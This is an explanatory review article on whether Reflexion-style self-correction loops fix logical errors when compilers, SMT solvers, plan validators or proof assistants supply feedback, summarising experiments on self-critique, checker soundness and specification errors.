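# Can Reflexion-style self-correction repair logical errors when a symbolic checker gives the feedback?

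## What is Reflexion-style self-correction, and what does a symbolic checker check?

In self-correction, a large language model revises its own answer without further training. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes*, divide the process into a first response, feedback on that response, and a refined response. Their definition includes revision without outside information, which they call intrinsic self-correction, and revision after feedback from a search engine, a person or a program. A symbolic checker is a program that can supply this feedback by judging a formal text, such as code, a plan or a proof, against fixed rules. Compilers, logic solvers and proof assistants are examples.

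Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is a self-correction loop in which a model writes a short note after each failure and reads it before its next try. Many variants now exist, so "Reflexion-style loop" here means any cycle in which a model answers, receives feedback, may write a note on what went wrong, and tries again with the same weights.

### The Reflexion algorithm

The original design has three roles and a memory. A language model fills the first and third roles, and the second can be filled by either a language model or an ordinary program.

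1. The Actor attempts the task. Its output is a trajectory, τ, which may be a single program or a long string of actions with the observations that followed them.
2. The Evaluator, M_e, computes a score, r = M_e(τ). In most of the experiments the score only separates success from failure.
3. After a failure, the Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the memory, and writes a few sentences on what went wrong and what to do instead.
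4. Those sentences go into the memory. It holds a fixed number of notes, usually one to three, because the Actor's prompt has limited room.
5. The Actor starts the next trial with the memory in its prompt. The loop ends when the Evaluator passes an attempt or the trials run out.

Reflexion changes only the prompt between trials, which is why Shinn and colleagues call it "verbal" reinforcement. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use the score to adjust the model's weights.

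One example in the Reflexion paper comes from AlfWorld, a text-based household simulation. The agent's task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, but took the mug to a desk that had no lamp and failed. It then wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have looked for the lamp first. On the second trial it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded. Using notes like this one, the agent completed 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks within 12 trials.

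The Evaluator differed from task to task, which affects how to read the results. In AlfWorld, the more successful version was a hand-written rule that triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. For HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the Evaluator passed an answer only if it exactly matched the dataset's. Kamoi and colleagues object that the correct answer isn't available in real use. The Actor never saw the dataset's answer, but the loop used it to decide which answers to keep and which to retry.

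This design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Reflexion agent for home automation that scores each action and keeps at most three reflections, dropping the oldest first.

### Self-Refine

Self-Refine, also from 2023, needs only one model and has no separate Evaluator. As *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the model writes a draft, criticizes it, and uses the criticism to write a new draft. It repeats this until it reaches a set number of rounds or the text stops improving. The model keeps revising the same piece of work, whereas a Reflexion agent starts afresh with lessons from an earlier trial.

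The survey credits the method with better and more reliable outputs. Kamoi and colleagues are more critical of the original experiments. They found that on some tasks, the prompts for the first draft contained instructions or examples that did not fit the task, including examples with wrong labels, while the prompts for revision were sound. Part of the measured gain therefore came from recovering from a bad prompt. Another task asked for a sentence containing five given words, which anyone can check by looking for the words. Success on that task is weak evidence that self-correction works on reasoning tasks, where later studies found intrinsic self-correction unreliable.

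### What Reflexion achieved in 2023, and with which tests

Reflexion became known for a result in programming. It solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions described in English, compared with 80% for GPT-4 in a single attempt. These figures are for models from early 2023, and the result is now of interest for how the loop obtained its feedback.

The loop had no access to the benchmark's hidden tests. The model wrote its own tests from the description, a parser discarded any that were not valid code, and the loop kept at most six. If a program passed these tests, the loop submitted it as the final answer. Shinn and colleagues then used the hidden tests to measure how often programs that had passed the model's tests were wrong.

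| Benchmark | GPT-4, one attempt | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% |

MBPP is another collection of short programming problems, and on its Python version the loop did worse than no loop. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to the false positives in the last column. That is probably part of the explanation, but the Rust version had nearly the same false-positive rate and still improved, perhaps because GPT-4 started with a lower score there and had more programs to repair. The tests also produced false negatives, and 59% of the MBPP Python programs that failed the model's own tests were in fact correct. Shinn and colleagues consider false negatives less harmful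 because the model can notice on reflection that a test is wrong and leave its code alone, whereas a false positive ends the loop.

The Reflexion paper also tested the parts of the loop separately on the 50 hard Rust problems. Reflection without tests lowered accuracy from 60% to 52%, because the model had no signal for when to stop and broke working code. Tests without reflection left accuracy at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%. That gain is only four more problems solved, too few to show how much the written reflection helps, but the harm from reflecting without tests is consistent with later findings.

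### What a checker is

A checker can be written as a function, C(x, S) = (v, d), where x is the formal text being checked and S is the specification, a formal statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. The verdict v is accept or reject. The diagnostic d is anything else the checker returns, such as an error message or a counterexample, and it may be empty. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the verdict for verified programs as a function that takes a specification and a program and returns 0 or 1.

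Diagnostics vary widely in detail. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale that runs from a bare "No, try again" to naming one fault to listing every fault in the plan. A checker with some planning ability can also propose a replacement for the faulty part. Two checkers may therefore reach identical verdicts but give the model very different information for correcting its plan.

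The main kinds of checker differ in what they read and in what they return on failure.

| Checker | Reads | Returns on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parser, type checker, compiler | A program | Error messages with their place in the text |
| SAT or SMT solver | Logical constraints | "Unsat", with a conflicting subset on request, or "unknown" |
| Answer-set solver | Rules and constraints | "Unsatisfiable", usually without a reason |
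| Planner | Actions, a starting state and a goal | A code for the type of failure |
| Plan validator | The planner's input and a plan | The step whose precondition does not hold, or the unmet goal |
| Proof assistant | A theorem and a proof | The failing step and what remains to prove |
| Test suite | A program | The failing input, with expected and actual output |

A compiler checks a program against a specification, which is the grammar and type rules of the language. It can reject a program that adds a number to a word, but it can't detect that a program adds where it was meant to multiply.

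SAT solvers work on formulas built from true-or-false variables, and SMT solvers extend them to integers, arrays and other data. In an example from Microsoft's guide to its solver Z3, an integer *a* must be less than 10, and a function applied to *a* must return less than 100. Z3 returns "sat" if some choice of values makes all the constraints true, "unsat" if none does, and "unknown" if it cannot tell. After "sat", the user can ask for the values. After "unsat", as cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* explains, the user can ask for an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be true together. Which answer counts as a failure depends on the question. If the constraints describe a timetable, "unsat" means that no timetable meets them. A program verifier commonly gives the solver the negation of the property to be proved, so "unsat" means the proof succeeded and "sat" comes with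 a counterexample.

Answer-set solvers take rules of the form "A holds if B holds and there is no reason to believe C", and compute the sets of facts that the rules support. Anything that no rule supports counts as false, so a forgotten rule can change the result without producing an error message.

Planners usually read PDDL, a language for describing actions by their preconditions and effects. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, while a plan validator such as VAL steps through a proposed sequence. Planners can fail in several ways, and a self-correction loop should distinguish them. L2P, a library for planning with language models, lists exit codes for the planner Fast Downward that distinguish an unsolvable problem, a search that ended without a plan, and a search that ran out of time or memory. Malformed input has its own codes, but according to *Exit Codes*,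 code 31 can mean either wrong command-line options or invalid PDDL. In a discussion on Fast Downward's issue tracker (2025), the developers explain how the code acquired both meanings by accident. A language model that receives only this code could rewrite a valid PDDL file when the actual error was a mistyped command.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the theorem is the specification, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. Verus, the tool that Agarwal and colleagues study, applies a similar idea to Rust programs. The specification consists of a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for them. Z3 checks the program against this specification. A successful check covers every valid input, not only those in a test suite. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish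 testing from proof.

### Soundness, completeness and determinism

A checker is sound for a specification if it accepts only texts that satisfy it, and complete if it accepts all texts that satisfy it. For example, suppose a suite has six correct tests for a function with one right output per input. The suite is sound and complete for the specification "gives the expected outputs for those six inputs". For the specification "gives the right output for every input", it is complete because every correct program passes, but it isn't sound because an incorrect program may also pass.

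Program verifiers tend to err in the opposite direction. Verus is designed to accept nothing that violates the specification, but it may reject a correct program because the proof lacks a step or Z3 runs out of time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compiled the specification into ordinary code and ran it on a test case when Verus could not determine whether the specification accepted that case. Rejecting a correct program is awkward in a repair loop because the model receives an error message about an answer that was right.

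Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the loop as a whole is sound if its checkers are sound and every answer must pass them, because it then returns nothing that is incorrect by the checkers' standard. Its completeness depends on the language model, which must at some point propose a correct candidate.

Researchers also use "sound" and "complete" to describe specifications, but they disagree about what the words mean. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound when it accepts nothing that the user's request rules out. Lahiri calls a specification sound when it rejects no correct program, which Agarwal and colleagues call complete. It is safer to use "sound" and "complete" only for checkers, and to call a specification too weak if it accepts wrong answers, too strong if it rejects right ones, and faithful if it does neither.

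Checkers are also deterministic, so the same input under the same settings gives the same output. Time limits are an exception in practice, since a slow machine can turn an acceptance into a timeout. Repeatable results can still be wrong, though people easily assume they are right. A guide from Linköping University describes a bug in the planner YAHSP3, which cannot handle a fact that becomes true at the start of an action and false at its end. The planner can then report that a solvable problem has no solution, and running it again gives the same wrong answer.

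A message can mislead even when the software has no bug. *Newbe question about searches* (Trappmann, 2021) describes a series of Fast Downward searches on a puzzle. Several ended with the message "Completely explored state space -- no solution!", although others found solutions, the best of them 112 steps long. Each message applied only to the search that produced it, with that search's settings. Fast Downward's exit code for those runs marks the search as incomplete, so the code was more accurate than the message, but a language model in a loop would probably have read the message.

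Logic solvers have a similar history. SMT-COMP's *Selected Benchmarks*, on a 2008 solver competition, reports that new evidence had led to changes in the recorded answers, "sat" or "unsat", for some of the problems. One remedy is for the solver to output a proof that a much simpler program can check, in a format such as SMTInterpol's *RESOLUTE*. This reduces the amount of code one has to trust, but it doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

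### Four kinds of error

A loop with a checker can go wrong in four ways. An example from Agarwal and colleagues illustrates all four. The request is for a program that takes a sorted list and a number *k* and returns the leftmost position of *k*, counting from zero, or −1 if *k* is not in the list.

A program or specification is **ill-formed** if it has a missing bracket, an undeclared name or a value of the wrong type. The parser or compiler rejects it and reports where the error is.

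**A contradictory or unsolvable problem.** Suppose the postcondition requires the output to be a position in the list where *k* appears, and doesn't allow −1. If the list doesn't contain *k*, no output can satisfy the postcondition, so no program can meet the specification on all inputs. A solver or planner can often detect this, but its result doesn't show whether the formal specification is wrong or the user asked for something impossible.

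**An answer can violate a fixed specification.** Suppose the specification correctly requires the leftmost position of *k*, counting from 0. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and *k* = 20, the program returns 3. Position 3 holds a 20, but the leftmost 20 is at position 1. A sound checker rejects the program, and a good diagnostic includes this input.

**An unfaithful specification.** Now the postcondition requires only that *k* be at the returned position, not that this be the leftmost occurrence. The answer 3 satisfies it, so the same program that failed before now passes, and the checker has worked correctly. This is a semantic omission, meaning that the formal text is well formed but lacks a condition contained in the request.

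A specification can also be unfaithful by adding a condition. For instance, it might require the numbers in the list to strictly increase, which excludes valid lists with repeated entries. Omitting a condition can also make the checker stricter. If the precondition leaves out that the list is sorted, the program has to work on unsorted lists too, and a correct binary search will fail to verify because it relies on the order. The model then gets an error message that points to its program, although the fault is in the specification. An omission from the postcondition, by contrast, can lead to false acceptance, where the loop accepts and returns a wrong answer.

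People overlook such gaps too. Lahiri discusses a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbids duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the common elements to appear in the result.

The checker can reject the first three kinds of error, but it can't detect an omission in a postcondition because it checks only the formal text, not the request the text was written from.

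### Who writes the specification

The usefulness of the check therefore depends on where S comes from. In some loops a person or a benchmark fixes S in advance, as when the model proves a theorem that somebody else has stated or proposes a plan for a domain that experts have described. The model can then change x but not S. In other loops the model also writes S. It translates a request in ordinary language into PDDL, logical constraints or a postcondition, a step known as formalisation, and a solver or verifier works from that translation. With a planner or an SMT solver, the formal problem may be the only thing the model writes, and the program computes the answer. A result then shows that the formal problem has a solution, but that problem may differ from the one the user had.

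Reflexion's programming experiments are loops in which the model writes S, because the same model wrote both the code and the tests. If it misread the description, the same mistake could enter both, and the program would pass. These experiments are easy to mistake for the other type of loop because running a test is mechanical and has a definite outcome.

Writing a good specification is also a separate skill from writing a good answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that gpt5.3-codex could solve, in Python, 153 of 187 programming problems for which it had written an incorrect specification. The strongest model they tested, gemini-3.1pro, wrote specifications that passed all their tests on 77.8% of the benchmark tasks.

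A person and a model can also share the work of writing the specification. Kambhampati and colleagues let a language model draft the description of a planning domain, then have a human expert correct and approve it before using it to check plans. Lahiri holds that only the user can decide whether a specification is correct, and wants tools that let the user check the doubtful points with as little effort as possible. Once a person has approved the specification and the model can no longer change it, a sound checker will let a wrong answer through only if that person missed something. If only the model has looked at the specification, a single misreading by the model is enough to let a wrong answer through.

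## What does a sound checker add to self-critique?

A model that corrects its own work has to judge whether its current answer is wrong and, if it is, write a better one. A sound checker takes over the judging. Researchers have tested how much this helps by running models with no outside feedback, with their own criticism, with only a checker's verdict, and with its full diagnostics.

### Revision without outside feedback

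*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction on three sets of questions where earlier studies had reported gains. GSM8K contains grade-school maths word problems, CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA is the Wikipedia question set that Reflexion also used. The model answered each question, reviewed its answer for problems, and used the review to answer again, revising at most twice.

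| Model and questions | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | Answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
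| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

In the last column, the loop compared each answer with the dataset's answer key and stopped when they matched. Earlier studies, including the Reflexion paper, used the key this way, and Huang and colleagues attribute the reported gains to it. Without the key, no model ended above its first score. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. Two other wordings of the review prompt did not help either, though with the milder one GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on each dataset.

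The models could repair some mistakes. In one GSM8K problem, a host buys 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests twice, but on review it identified the error and corrected its answer from $18 to $24. In another problem, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a man spends $75 on yogurt in 30 days. When the prompt told it to find problems with that answer, it reported a mistake and changed the answer to a wrong one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones.

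Simple arithmetic shows why this matters most for accurate models. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *b* the share of those that revision breaks, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*.

For GPT-4 on GSM8K, *a* is 0.955, so the model would have to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate *b* at which it breaks correct ones to keep its accuracy from falling. The answer key makes *b* zero because the loop stops at a correct answer and never revises it. A complete checker also makes *b* zero, and a sound one keeps the loop from stopping at a wrong answer.

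Huang and colleagues found that weak comparisons had inflated other results as well. One Self-Refine task asked for text containing 20 to 30 given words, but the prompt for the first draft did not clearly require all of them. With the original prompts, self-correction raised word coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. After Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%. They also tested a method in which several copies of a model debate an answer. On GSM8K, debate scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses (self-consistency) scored 88.2%.

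### Finding an error and fixing it

These experiments don't show whether the models fail at finding errors or at correcting them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues separated the two in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of shuffled objects. For four kinds, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step, and they agreed with one another almost perfectly. For the fifth kind, a program marked the first wrong step.

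Models did much worse at the same task. GPT-4, the best of the five, named the right step, or correctly reported that there was no error, in 52.9% of cases. Models reported more errors in correct solutions when the prompt required them to judge every step separately, and especially when they had to reason about each one.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the location of the first error. They discarded that step and everything after it, sampled a different step, and let the model continue from there. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen step.

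| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Correct answers broken, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Correct answers could become wrong because a solution sometimes contains a wrong step but still reaches the right answer. Knowing the true location clearly helped, but "can correct them" is generous, because even then most wrong answers stayed wrong. On most tasks, about half of the fixes also occurred when the program restarted from a random step. The net effect again depends on the starting accuracy. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on shuffled objects, the procedure would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it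 from 99% to 92.8%.

Error locations can be useful even when some are wrong. In simulations with a deliberately unreliable locator, correction fixed more answers than it broke on most tasks once the locator was right about 60 to 70% of the time. A small model, tested on each task after training on the other four, located errors better than PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, well below that threshold.

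Kamoi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a survey of the field. They find that models can usually refine an answer when the feedback is reliable, and that generating reliable feedback is the bottleneck. They identify three conditions under which self-correction works:

- Reliable feedback is available from outside the model, for example from a code interpreter or a logic solver.
- Researchers have trained the model to give or use feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples.
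- The answer is unusually easy to check, for example because it is a list whose items the model can verify one at a time.

Kamoi and colleagues also ask whether the first answer had access to everything the revision had. A search engine used only for revision gives self-correction an unfair advantage, since it could have improved the first answer too. A code interpreter has nothing to run until a program exists, so they consider it fair to use one only for revision. The same reasoning applies to plan validators and proof assistants.

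One of their examples of an easily checked task is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Any calculator can check an answer. The next experiment tested whether a language model can do so reliably.

### Self-critique against a sound checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains. Two were the Game of 24 and graph colouring, in which the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The other two were STRIPS planning domains, whose problems can be written in PDDL. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to restack blocks. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same kind of problem with unrelated words, such as "succumb" for an action.

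They chose these problems because each has many possible answers. On a multiple-choice question, a model told that an option is wrong can try another, so it will eventually succeed even if it reasons poorly. They also needed problems where a program can check any answer. SymPy, a mathematics library, evaluated the expressions in the Game of 24, a short Python loop checked every connection in a graph, and the plan validator VAL stepped through the plans.

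In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged and criticized it in response to a second prompt. If it rejected the answer, the criticism went into a new prompt with all earlier attempts and criticisms. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds. In the next three conditions, a checker replaced the critic and returned only "wrong", the first error, or all errors. The Game of 24 had no all-errors condition, because the only error to report is the expression's wrong value.

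Another condition removed all feedback. The program sent GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly, without showing it earlier failures, until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The last condition had no checker, and the program returned the most common of 15 answers.

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
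| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Checker: verdict only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Checker: first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Checker: all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Re-asking, 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Re-asking, 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four domains, while every condition with a checker raised it in all four. The GPT-4 version tested dates from June 2023, so the absolute scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparison between conditions is more informative because every condition used the same model and problems.

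Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback made very little difference, and that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound checker. That fits three of the domains, where scores at different feedback levels differ by at most four problems in 100. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above what re-asking achieved even with 25 attempts. Listing all the errors did slightly worse than naming only the first. So a diagnostic can add a good deal to a verdict, although it did so only in the domain where GPT-4 was already strongest. In Mystery Blocksworld, where the actions are disguised, the same kind of message brought no gain over the bare verdict.

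Re-asking also uses fewer tokens per attempt. A prompt that accumulates old attempts gets longer every round, so the total number of tokens processed grows with the square of the number of rounds, whereas with re-asking it grows linearly.

### Why rejecting correct answers lowers the score

To explain the failure of self-critique, Stechly and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with the checkers'.

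| Domain | Correct answers that GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) |
| Graph colouring | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 25 of 382 (6.5%) |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 64 of 345 (18.6%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) |

Overall accuracy makes some of these verdicts look better than they are. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 judged 79.6% of plans correctly, but a critic that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%, because most of the plans were wrong. In graph colouring, GPT-4 scored 72.4%, while rejecting everything would have scored 76.4%.

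A rejected correct answer doesn't count as a failure right away. The loop discards it and asks for another, and the damage depends on how good the next one is. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability *p*, that the critic rejects a correct answer with probability β, and that it accepts a wrong one with probability α. It then rejects an attempt with probability

*r* = *p*β + (1 − *p*)(1 − α).

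If the loop allows *K* attempts and returns the last one whatever the critic thinks of it, the final answer is correct with probability

*p*(1 − β)(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*K*−2)) + *r*^(*K*−1)*p*.

The first part covers correct answers that the critic accepts, and the second covers loops that run out of attempts and happen to end on a correct answer. A critic that rejects everything has β = 1 and α = 0, so *r* = 1 and the expression equals *p*. Such a critic wastes computation, but it wouldn't lower the score if later attempts were as good as the first.

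For graph colouring, the measured values are *p* = 0.16, β = 0.958 and α = 0.065. With *K* = 15, the formula gives about 13%, down slightly from 16%, but the observed score was 2%. Most of the fall must therefore come from later attempts being worse than the first. This matches Stechly and colleagues' report that the loop rejected most answers and then timed out on later, worse ones.

GPT-4's criticisms probably contributed to this. In graph colouring, they cited connections that did not exist and misstated the colours of points, often while missing the actual conflict. In the planning domains, GPT-4 was often wrong about whether an action's preconditions held. In the Game of 24, it was given expressions that all equalled 24. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some that it had evaluated correctly. By the later rounds, the prompt contained a long history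 of such criticisms, and the model was revising its answers to address them.

An imperfect critic can still be useful. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected relatively few correct plans, and self-critique raised the score from 40% to 55%. But GPT-4 also accepted almost a fifth of the wrong plans, and each acceptance ended the loop when a sound checker would have let it continue.

### What the verdict alone buys

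With a sound and complete checker, a single correct attempt is enough. If the attempts are independent and each is correct with probability *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 15, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 0.965. A model that is right one time in five would solve almost every problem, even though it learned nothing from its failed attempts and was told only that they were wrong.

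This calculation assumes that *p* is the same for every problem. Suppose instead that the model solves half of the problems with probability 0.4 per attempt and can never solve the other half. The average is still 0.2, but the expected share of problems solved after 15 attempts is 0.4998, and more attempts can't raise it above 0.5. In general, the limit is the share of problems for which *p* is above zero. For any given average *p*, variation between problems lowers the result for every *k* greater than 1.

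The scores from the re-asking condition show that the variation is large. In the table below, the formula uses GPT-4's single-answer score in each domain as *p* for every problem in that domain.

| Domain | Single answer | Formula, 15 attempts | Observed | Formula, 25 attempts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 72% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 99% | 44% |
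| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99% | 68% | over 99% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 64% | 14% |

The single-answer scores are rough because they rest on one answer per problem, but no plausible error in them would close these gaps. With ten extra attempts, GPT-4 solved only four more problems in graph colouring and four more in Blocksworld. It seems to have had a fair chance of solving some problems and almost no chance of solving others.

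Unlike a verdict, a diagnostic can change the probability of success on a problem where fresh attempts keep failing. The 87% in Blocksworld, against 72% after 25 fresh attempts, is evidence that naming an error sometimes does this. There is no such evidence in graph colouring, where feedback never did better than re-asking.

The checker's verdict also identifies correct answers that a vote would miss. In the Game of 24, at least one of 15 attempts was correct on 28 problems, but the most common answer was correct on only six. Voting is at a disadvantage in these domains because problems have many correct answers, which split the vote, while a checker can identify a correct answer that appears only once.

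### What newer models and critics change

Later studies report more mixed results for revision without a checker. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 self-correction methods on seven datasets, with about 100 questions from each. Averaged over several models, Reflexion without external tools lowered accuracy on five of six datasets, by 10 to 19 points. With tools, it raised accuracy on all six, by 2 to 8 points. The tools were mainly sources of information, such as search engines, so the benchmark doesn't test a sound checker, but its results agree in direction with the earlier work.

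Self-Refine improved scores on all six datasets without any tools. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it gained 22 points. That gain is hard to interpret because the average starting score was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing in the test's usual four-option form, so something other than weak reasoning probably held down the first scores. On GSM8K, telling the models to reason step by step gained 5.5 points in a single pass, slightly more than Self-Refine's 5.3. This suggests that revision partly gave the models a second chance to do what a better first prompt would have asked for. It doesn't explain the result on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Self-Refine gained 6.7 points and step-by-step prompting lost 2.5. Tie and colleagues found little further gain for DeepSeek-V3, which had already been trained to self-correct.

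*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) also revises the claim that models can't find their own errors. In its experiments, eight open models wrote exactly one reasoning step per paragraph. When an answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, and the program restarted the reasoning from there. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of these restarts kept only correct steps, compared with 17% to 67% when the model had to quote the faulty passage from an ordinary block of text. Restarts that kept only correct steps succeeded 2.7 times as often as the others. The majority view of three Claude models, rather than human annotation, served as the reference for where the first error was.

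In that experiment, the model received feedback from an answer key on which answers were wrong, and accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points. Three of the six test sets were multiple-choice, so repeated attempts could succeed by elimination. The results on AIME, a mathematics competition in which guessing rarely works, are better evidence. Llama-70B's accuracy rose from 45% to 63%, and the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 32% to 59%.

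Without the key, the models had to decide for themselves which answers to revise. Across all models, the method fixed 10.8% of wrong answers and broke 3.9% of correct ones. By the earlier revision formula, those rates raise a model's accuracy only if it starts below about 73%. As the rounds went on, the critics also got worse at recognizing the correct answers still in the loop.

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. In the best version of the unaided method, six of the eight models changed by between −0.4 and +3.9 points, while the two GPT-OSS models gained 15.9 and 22.2. GPT-OSS-120B went from 28% to 83% on AIME. This is the clearest case of successful intrinsic self-correction in these studies, but separating the method into steps explains little of the gain, since plain Self-Refine reached 78%. The first answers were also weaker than the model could have produced,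 because Samanta and colleagues left its separate reasoning phase empty when it wrote them. Those answers averaged only about 530 tokens, whereas the later self-checking used about 10,000 per problem, so much of the gain may come from thinking for longer.

Training can make a model a better critic, but training it to solve problems doesn't reliably improve its criticism. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*) used reinforcement learning to train two groups of small Qwen models. One group was rewarded for solving maths problems, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. All the models then judged solutions written by a different model.

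| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge helped every model, but its advantage over ordinary training was small for the largest one, and Chen and colleagues did not test models above seven billion parameters or tasks outside mathematics. The models trained to judge also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them, while using fewer tokens. The 7B model trained to judge averaged 38.4% accuracy with about a quarter of the tokens, compared with 38.9% for the one trained to solve. Training still relied on a program that checked answers against a key. The resulting critic is wrong about three times in ten, compared with five in ten for random guessing, so it is far less reliable than a sound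 checker.

The remaining option is to have a stronger model judge the answers. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, took four answers to each maths problem from small models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. If the answers disagreed, a judge examined them, and a fixed rule either chose one that the judge had accepted or kept the majority answer. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy rose above the majority vote by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on three benchmarks. When the small model judged its own answers with the same prompt and rule, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, though the 2.2-point drop could be due to chance.

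Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference with a likelihood ratio:

Λ = Pr(judge accepts | answer is correct) / Pr(judge accepts | answer is wrong).

Votes are also evidence, so an acceptance should overturn the majority only if its Λ is large enough to outweigh them. In their development data, an answer with three votes out of four was correct 77.8% of the time and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time. Choosing the one-vote answer over the three-vote answer therefore requires a Λ above 32. The small models' acceptances of their own answers had a Λ of 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on a set of harder problems, too low to overturn any majority. The stronger judge's acceptances had a Λ of 47.5 on GSM8K and 11.8 on the harder problems.

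The small models often looked at the right evidence and misread it. In one problem, a girl earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. A small model quoted this condition word for word and then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, so the denominator of Λ is zero, Λ has no upper limit, and one acceptance outweighs any number of votes. This holds only if the checker's verdict is final, because a model that reads a solver's output and draws its own conclusion can still accept a wrong answer.

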